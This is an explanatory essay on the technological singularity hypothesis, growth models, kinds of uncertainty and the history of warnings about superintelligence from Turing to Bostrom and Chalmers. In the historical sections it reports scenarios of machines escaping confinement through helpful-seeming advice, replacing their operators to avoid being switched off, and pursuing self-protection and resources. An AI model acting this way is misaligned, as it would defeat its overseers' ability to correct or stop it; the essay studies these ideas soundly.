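# Does uncertainty about a technological singularity justify caution? The arguments and the critiques of their technical basis

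## What a technological singularity is and what it means to be uncertain about one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by a very rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. By the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann was applying the word to the future of the human race, and the novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism usually proposed for a singularity, which he called an intelligence explosion. Each generation of machines would design a better one, faster than the last. The process would end in superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all intellectual tasks.

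Nobody has shown that a technological singularity will happen. Many of the people who worry about one accept this, and argue that humanity should be careful because the outcome is unknown and the stakes are enormous. Sceptics answer that the claims about growth lack technical support and that not knowing is a poor reason for doing anything in particular. Both sides use the word "uncertain", but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

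The question has become a practical one, because AI systems in late 2026 already do part of the work of AI research. At the AI company Anthropic they complete about a quarter of it with only high-level human supervision, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this automation through international coordination, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

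### The three parts of the singularity hypothesis

Writers on the singularity disagree about what would cause it, whether it would take hours or decades, and whether the new minds would be machines or altered humans. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 essay collection, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that the accounts share two features, acceleration and discontinuity. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), adds that a singularity hypothesis must specify what is accelerating. He defines it as the claim that a chosen quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will end in a break in human history.

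The choice of quantity matters because some quantities are easier to measure than others. Authors have tracked computations per second per dollar, total economic output and several other things. Thorstad examines Good's version, in which the quantity is the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves. Anyone can look up how much computing a dollar buys, but no comparable measure exists for intelligence far above the human level. Eden and colleagues concede that IQ scores may become meaningless there.

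Some sceptics deny that general intelligence is a coherent notion, but Thorstad grants that it is for the sake of argument. Several recent economic models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency instead, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing yields. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that such a model is better labelled a model of a labour explosion, with vastly more workers of the same ability. He treats it as a lower bound, because the machines could also work on becoming cleverer. That seems fair, but it leaves the step from very many researchers to minds far beyond ours without a model.

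"Accelerating" also needs a definition. Something that goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3 grows by the same absolute amount each time, but to keep the same relative rate it would have to go from 2 to 4. A quantity that doubles every year therefore speeds up in absolute terms while its percentage growth rate stays constant. Most advocates of the hypothesis mean that the percentage rate itself rises.

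Thorstad collects some answers to how large the break would have to be. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Growth would have to stay fast through many multiplications to reach either level, which is a much stronger claim than that it starts fast.

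Chan and colleagues use a less demanding definition of an intelligence explosion: an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Such a process would count even if it stalled after a year, well before AI surpassed humans by as much as humans surpass mice, which is Chalmers's threshold. Evidence for it is therefore not by itself evidence for a singularity in Thorstad's sense, and some of Thorstad's objections do not apply to it.

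### Three claims that people confuse with it

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. AISafety.info, a project that publishes introductions to AI safety, says the word is used inconsistently and is now rare among AI alignment researchers. Three related claims cause most of the confusion.

The broadest idea of a singularity is that technology in general keeps speeding up. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates the resulting transformation to about 2045. The argument is that progress has long been accelerating, that there is reason to expect several more decades of the same, and that by then the change will have remade bodies, minds and economies. This does not require any machine to redesign itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that in their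 strong forms this idea and the idea of an intelligence explosion conflict. Someone who extends today's smooth curves to 2099 is assuming that the arrival of minds smarter than ours would not bend them, but an intelligence explosion would.

People also treat "machines will reach human level" as if it implied "there will be a singularity". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly at the human level, from artificial superintelligence (ASI). Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines may approach human intelligence, but still rejects the singularity hypothesis. Machines could also overtake humans without their progress accelerating. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises at a steady pace from a very low start. Observers barely notice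 for decades because they are bad at telling one sub-human level from another. When the machines then pass through the narrow range of human intelligence, it looks like a sudden leap.

The remaining claim, which goes back to Vinge, is that nobody can foresee what happens after some point. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play as well as it does. Advocates often compare the point to the event horizon of a black hole, which hides whatever lies inside. This is a claim about what humans can know, and it could hold after a slow transition as well as a fast one. In its strongest form, it is also a problem for the case for caution, because if the future beyond superintelligence were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could say that disaster is one of the more likely outcomes.

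### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies the total by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who modelled the idea in 1985. In this example, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. With each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would occur by year four. The table compares this path with linear and exponential paths that start from the same level and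 also double in the first two years.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

At year two the columns are identical. An observer with only those two readings could not tell which path the quantity was on.

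In all three cases, a quantity A grows at a speed of k × A^p, where k is a constant. Growth is linear when p = 0, exponential when p = 1, and hyperbolic when p is anything above 1, even 1.01. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years. In the hyperbolic model of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading advocate of caution, intelligence increases a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

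Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. The usual view is that a hyperbola might describe part of the path well, over a very large range of capability, before some limit applies. Ord also shows that a quantity can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. For example, if a quantity A grows at a speed of A × log A, it grows doubly exponentially but stays finite at every date.

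One forecast of hyperbolic growth has just failed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of human population estimates and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. (The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday.) They had a good reason to expect faster than exponential growth, because people can think, while bacteria in a dish only double, as Hart (2026) explains in *News just in*. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula's doubling time was about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its projections held up fairly well until around 1993. They then went wrong because people chose to have fewer children,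 which the model did not include. Thorstad uses the case as a warning against projecting fast growth forward. It is only one case, and machines would not slow their growth by choosing to have fewer children, but it shows that a curve can fit well for three decades after its publication and still be wrong about how the growth ends.

### What "uncertain" can mean

In the strict sense, a person faces risk when they know the chances of each outcome but not which one will happen. A fair die, for example, has one chance in six of landing on a four. Two people who disagree about that can settle it by counting the faces or by rolling the die a few thousand times.

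More often there is nothing to count. An editor asked whether a particular first novel will still be in print in fifty years might say 5 percent, while a colleague who has read just as much might say 20. Each number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Each can be used, for example to place a bet, but neither person can show the other to be wrong, and either might change their estimate a lot after one good conversation.

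In other cases, even a credence seems made up because no well-founded probabilities are available. This is called deep uncertainty. If someone in 1820 had asked a London banker for the probability that electricity would destroy more jobs than it created by 1920, the banker would not have known what uses electricity would have or which trades would exist. He could have named a number if pressed, but he would have had no better reason for 30 percent than for 70 percent.

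Uncertainty about a singularity includes both kinds, and a recent mathematical model helps to separate them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements to AI as arriving at random moments, more often as the AI gets better. In this model, chance affects when the explosion comes but not whether it comes. An explosion is certain if research effort yields returns above a threshold, and impossible otherwise. Uncertainty about the date resembles the die, because even a forecaster who knew every parameter would stay unsure of it, and the spread of the remaining time, relative to its length, would not narrow as the explosion approached.

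The returns themselves are a fact about the world that researchers can estimate only roughly, so a probability that they exceed the threshold is a credence, like the editor's. If a forecaster is sure that the returns are above the threshold but cannot exclude that they are only barely above it, her average waiting time in the model is infinite, because very slow explosions raise the average without limit. With one set of illustrative values and a "doubling time" of 4.5 months, the simplified version without randomness reaches infinity after about 11.5, 16.7 or 19 months, depending on how "doubling time" is interpreted. Li and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts.

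All of this assumes that the formula is right, and Ord's work suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. In the formula with the exponent p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity. But when Ord models progress as a series of separate steps that each take time, faster-than-exponential growth that never becomes infinite is the normal case. Nobody has a list of all the formulas that AI research might follow, let alone a justified probability for each, so this uncertainty seems closest to the banker's predicament.

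What uncertainty about a singularity implies depends on the kind of uncertainty. Someone who can assign a probability to a singularity, even tentatively, can multiply it by the size of the stakes. That calculation isn't possible under deep uncertainty, where there is no probability to multiply, so a person needs either another decision rule or a reason to adopt a number anyway.

### Five questions that the dispute mixes

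Of the five questions, whether a singularity is possible is the easiest to answer yes to, but that answer settles the least. Thorstad's objections are not meant to show that a singularity is physically impossible. How likely it is is a separate question, and he argues for a low credence. In his view, we have no reason to expect a period of extremely fast growth just because the evidence fails to rule one out. Chan and colleagues consider the newer evidence on automated research preliminary and mixed, but think it points to a real possibility of an explosion in their weaker sense.

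Whether a singularity would be harmful is a separate question from whether it is likely. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, observes that writers use "singularity" both for the rise of dangerous machines and for a future in which enhanced humans escape disease and ageing. Even within the machine scenario, Chan and colleagues expect faster medical cures as well as a risk of losing control.

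Even if a singularity would be harmful, caution might not help, because a protective measure can fail, come too late or do damage of its own. Chan and colleagues, who support preparing powers to slow automated research, warn that a badly designed power could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. A person could think a singularity is both likely and dangerous and still oppose a particular measure for reasons like these.

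Another question is whose judgement should count. Specialists have not agreed with one another, and their emphasis has shifted. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-chaired a panel of AI researchers that regretted the tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes, and the panel's report appeared among the sceptical essays in the 2012 collection. In 2026 he joined Chan and other co-authors in urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

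## Early warnings about superintelligent machines, 1951 to 2014

The fear that machines might take over is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of such ideas on the forum LessWrong, recounts that in 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and urged people to destroy them all. The mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both mentioned Butler when they discussed the subject in the 1950s. Both knew computers at first hand, and neither proposed destroying them. Some later writers wanted superintelligent machines as early as possible, and at least one of them publicly changed his mind.

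### Turing and Wiener

Turing gave a BBC radio talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* in May 1951. Most of it concerned whether a machine could think, and his argument was technical. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can imitate any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine of that kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that this assumed the brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. It would also require a computer probably at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and a program that nobody knew how to write.

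Turing's warning takes up a few sentences near the end, and he gives much less argument for it. He said that if machines could think, they might think better than we do. Even if people kept them subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, humanity would feel humbled. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which worries nobody because they have not become much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and would almost certainly come within a thousand years, if it came at all. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote". He expected that machines that could pass for human would probably exist by the end of the century. He recommended no precautions, and hoped that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think themselves.

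In another talk from about the same time, which lukeprog quotes, Turing went further, saying that machine thinking, once begun, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Scholars dispute how seriously he meant this, and some read it as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, but he did not work out how far or how fast they would improve.

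Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, offered a more developed argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He set out to refute the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program IBM had developed, which reviewed the record of past games and changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

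Wiener also argued that people may be able to understand everything a machine does, but too slowly to act in time, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. To stop a harmful process, a person needs both the power to intervene and the information that it is time to do so. None of this requires a machine cleverer than its owner. Wiener expected that, for a long time at least, the brain would still be better than machines at some level.

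Wiener relied mostly on stories to show how such a machine could lead to disaster. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In one of Wiener's own examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. In another, a machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival. These examples cannot show how likely such a disaster is, but they describe a specific fault, in which the machine pursues the goal it was given rather than the one intended.

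Wiener's advice followed from this. People should be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and their understanding of machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. He gave no date for any catastrophe. Friends of his expected master-level chess programs in 10 to 25 years, but he would not make such a prediction himself because he was not a chess expert. (The chess computer Belle reached master level in 1983, just inside their range.)

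### Good's hopes and his reported change of mind

I. J. Good worked under Turing as a statistician at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, and later assessed an early artificial neural network, the Perceptron, for IBM. His assessment, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), described an intelligence explosion, which he called an "explosion", six years before his famous paper. He wrote that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

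He also expected little warning, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. The world might then pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This early proposal for making the change safer called for more research.

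Good was more optimistic three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more again. He based this on an analogy with evolution, which took billions of years to produce a baby, only a million of which involved human forms. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would decide to connect themselves into one. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be excellent translators but uninspired poets, but he thought it "odds on" that no such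 ceiling existed.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, roughly what later writers call a superintelligence. Good offered little argument for this claim. He said that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the problems they created as well as older ones. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a 2013 book, Barrat suggests that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, war and pollution.

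The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of Good's paper. Much of the rest is a technical theory of how groups of neurons store and recall meaning. If correct, that theory would help someone build the first superintelligent machine, but it would not show that later improvements would keep coming quickly. Good described his conclusions as primarily his opinions.

Good was also unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. Another author had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain". He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Later accounts often omit that condition.

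Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider the possibility. This is an early and clear form of the argument from uncertainty. On that basis he made a modest request, that people thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980. He also explained why being ready to switch off the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

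According to Barrat, Good eventually reversed the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, Good wrote a third-person biography of himself, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, remembered that he had changed his mind and gave Barrat a copy of the biography. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

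Good probably wrote the remark, but the only public evidence is Barrat's transcription of a private document. The IEEE Computer Society confirms the award, but its biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, does not include the remark. Barrat's account also has small errors. It places Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley and gives his birth year as 1915, while the society's biography gives Hut 8 and 1916. These errors do not affect the quotation, which Barrat gives at length and which includes another line that does appear in the 1965 paper.

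Good's reversal was also less complete than Barrat makes it sound. Barrat had grouped him with the optimists, yet Good had mentioned extermination as early as 1959. Good's view of which outcome was more likely seems to have changed, and he gave competition between countries as the reason, without reporting any new finding about machines.

### Vinge's four routes and his case against a ban

Vinge had given the same reason five years earlier. Besides writing novels, he worked in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described four ways in which greater than human intelligence might arrive:

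- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity.
- People might become so closely linked to computers that one could reasonably call them superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the variety of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware. If hardware stopped improving, all three would be less likely to succeed.

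Vinge's forecast also rested mainly on hardware. It had improved steadily for decades, and from this he concluded that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

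He said he had only analogies for what would follow. Animals adapt mostly as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from other animals. The comparison illustrates how large the change would be, but it gives no estimate of how quickly one generation of machines could improve on the last.

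Vinge also considered that the singularity might never come, and sometimes tried to imagine the symptoms of such a world. He allowed that the well-known arguments against thinking machines by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be sound. It was also unclear how much computing a brain does. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, and a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

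If any of these doubts were right, Vinge wrote, we might never see a singularity. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, although it would also be an end of progress.

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else" will get it first. He did not examine whether countries could agree on a ban and check that others were complying.

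Vinge also argued that confining the machine would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. He thought that building in strict rules would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous versions without them. He considered human extinction possible, and not necessarily the most frightening outcome.

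This left him with little to recommend. He said people could still influence the starting conditions, though they might not know which changes were right. He suggested more work on amplifying human intelligence, for example through chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He had hoped to conclude that this was clearly safer than AI, but could not, because enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite and would carry an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly.

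### How the dated predictions have turned out

Unlike most early writers, Good and Vinge gave dates that can be checked. The table compares their predictions with the situation in December 2026.

| Author and year | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) | Wrong |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that redesign themselves and transform science by 1978 | Wrong |
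| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine more probable than not before the end of the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater than human intelligence within thirty years (by March 2023) | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Not before 2005 | Right |
| Vinge, 1993 | Not after 2030 | Still open |

In 1959 Good also made a looser estimate, that the odds favoured a useful artificial brain within a hundred years. Today's AI systems arguably meet that description, more than thirty years early. The 1965 forecast is harder to judge, because someone who says "more probable than not" expects to be wrong fairly often, and one miss does not refute him. Still, Good named three dates in seven years, and the machine had not been built by any of them. He was also too optimistic about hardware. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial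 processors reached that speed only around 2000.

In 1965 Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, run a great many operations in parallel, learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and be fluent in ordinary language. This describes the leading AI systems of 2026 well. Good had also written a book on estimating probabilities, and knew more than almost anyone about estimating them for events that have never occurred. He still predicted the machine's date badly, so a correct picture of a technology seems to be little help in predicting when it will arrive.

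Whether Vinge's prediction holds depends on what counts as superhuman. In 1993 he remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a generous reading of his third route, the event had therefore happened before his window opened. The first route gives a fairer test. AI systems now outperform the best people at some intellectual tasks and do part of the work of AI research, but they do not yet surpass people at everything. Vinge's outer date is four years away and looks far more plausible than it did ten years ago.

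The warning sign he described, a levelling off of hardware performance in the early 2000s, appeared only in part. The speed of individual processors stalled at about that time, but manufacturers responded by running more of them in parallel, and total computing power kept growing.

### Joy, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Seven years after Vinge dismissed bans, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked for one. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to meeting Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, reported that Joy wanted a broad public debate and raised the possibility of voluntarily giving up some kinds of research.

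Joy's one technical reason of his own was that computers would keep improving rapidly. He had expected this to end in about 2010, but progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He relied mostly on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for the step from powerful computers to dangerous robots. Moravec saw the same danger but had drawn the opposite conclusion. According to lukeprog, he argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that we have little choice, because a deadly virus or an asteroid will come sooner or later, and a more capable civilization has a better chance of surviving it.

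Joy could cite biological weapons as a precedent for a useful ban, since the United States had given them up unilaterally and most countries had then renounced them by treaty. But the precedent also supports Vinge's view that bans are useless, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and went on to run a large secret weapons programme.

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first agreed with Moravec. In the late 1990s he wanted the singularity as soon as possible, because he believed every day of delay meant more deaths from disease and old age that a superintelligence could prevent. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and act on it. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about the singularity.

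In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he no longer assumed that good behaviour would come with intelligence, and he set out a long design for an AI that would keep benevolent goals while rewriting itself. The argument is technical in form, though he had no working system to test it on. He still opposed regulation and giving up research, and he still wanted to move fast, partly because he feared that dangerous nanotechnology would come first.

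He gave up his old position over the next few years and described the change in blog posts in 2008. He had come to think that an AI could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, and that his original project might have killed everyone if it had succeeded. He changed his mind because of reasoning about goals, not because of new evidence that machines would improve quickly.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" argued for working out how to make AI safe before anyone built a powerful one. He illustrated how suddenly an AI's intelligence could grow with the first nuclear reactor, where the outcome depended on whether each fission set off slightly more or slightly fewer than one further fission. The physics is sound, but the reactor is only an analogy, since nobody had measured the corresponding number for AI. He gave several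 reasons for assuming that intelligence could jump by an arbitrarily large amount. He thought such jumps were probable, but he also called the assumption the conservative one. To that extent, caution was a premise of his argument as well as its conclusion. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* started from Good's 1965 paragraph and described the growth of self-improving machines as an open problem.

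In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), Nick Bostrom estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. If hardware kept improving at its usual rate, computers would pass the upper figure between 2015 and 2024. He presented this as a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century. In a later postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent but said the possibility deserved to be taken seriously. Readers could check his technical argument about hardware, but it offered much less evidence about software, for which he relied on neuroscientists learning enough about the brain to copy its methods.

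Bostrom at first recommended building superintelligence soon, despite its dangers. His 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" described a superintelligence that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth into them. Yet he concluded that the way to minimize overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of advanced nanotechnology if it came first, whereas people would have to survive the dangers of both if nanotechnology came first. Good had taken a similar position in 1965 but had not given a reason for it.

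By 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the emphasis had moved from speed to preparation. He argued that almost any final goal can be combined with high intelligence, and that most goals would give a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. He added a simple model of explosive growth and pointed to how much value a catastrophe could remove from the far future. He supported his claims about goals with philosophical arguments and thought experiments, not tests on real systems. He also used analogies, comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

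In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wanted more research on how to control a superintelligence, and international collaboration so that rival projects would not cut corners on safety. He did not call for a ban. He warned in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and that he might have missed considerations that would overturn some or all of his conclusions.

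## The argument that machine intelligence would grow explosively

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph, and two philosophers later tried to make his reasoning exact. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided it into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step failed. Bostrom (2014) expressed it as a formula in *Superintelligence*. Both versions depend on how much better a machine becomes at improving machines as it becomes more intelligent, which is unknown.

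### Good's reasoning and Chalmers's premises

Suppose people build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine can design a better one than people can. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be or how long each step would take, and without knowing both, nobody can tell whether improvement would be explosive or slow.

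Chalmers's version has three premises:

1. Human-level AI will exist within centuries.
2. If human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If AI more intelligent than any human exists, superintelligence will follow within decades.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will exist within a few centuries, and he qualifies this conclusion and each premise with the words "absent defeaters". He keeps the dates deliberately loose. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

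Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman pointed out a flaw in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have evolved on only a tiny share of planets, and anyone reasoning about it must live on one of them, so its evolution on Earth may not show that it is easy to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly for this reason. Thorstad is willing to grant something close to the first premise, which is easier to accept now that AI systems do part of the work of AI research.

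The second premise depends on whether people reach human-level AI by a method that can easily be improved to produce greater intelligence, which Chalmers calls an "extendible" method. Human reproduction produces human-level minds, but, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer either. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems came from machine learning, which counts in favour of the premise.

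He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him give the argument as a talk in New York, wrote on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the clause reduced the argument to saying that something is true unless something proves it untrue. This criticism would be fair if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, but the published definition is narrower. For example, a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not be a defeater. It would make the third premise false, because the machines would lack the ability.

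The clause limits what the argument can prove. A decision not to build such machines is a defeater, and Chalmers thought motivational defeaters like this were the most likely reason a singularity would not happen. His argument therefore doesn't support Vinge's view that the singularity will happen if it can. Chalmers did hear Vinge's reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. Their consensus was that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

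### Why equal gains run away and shrinking gains level off

The explosion comes from the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI to surpass humans is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers and is the best system they could build. If the thesis holds, the AI is also at least 10 percent better at design, so it can build a system at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its designers could build, which is the AI itself. Each later generation gains at least 10 percent in the same way.

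He also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table shows both chains, starting from a human level of 1. It also shows an intermediate chain in which the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the first gain.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%) | Gains shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%) |
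|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

When every gain is 10 percent, each one applies to a larger base, so the amounts added keep growing, from 0.1 to 0.11 to 0.121 and so on. Intelligence passes 100 times the human level at generation 49. When each gain is half the last, the amounts added also shrink by about half each time, and their total never exceeds about 21 percent, however long the machines go on improving themselves. The intermediate chain has no upper limit, but it would need about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100 times the human level. A sceptic therefore needs to show only that the gains would keep shrinking fairly quickly, not that self-improvement would stop.

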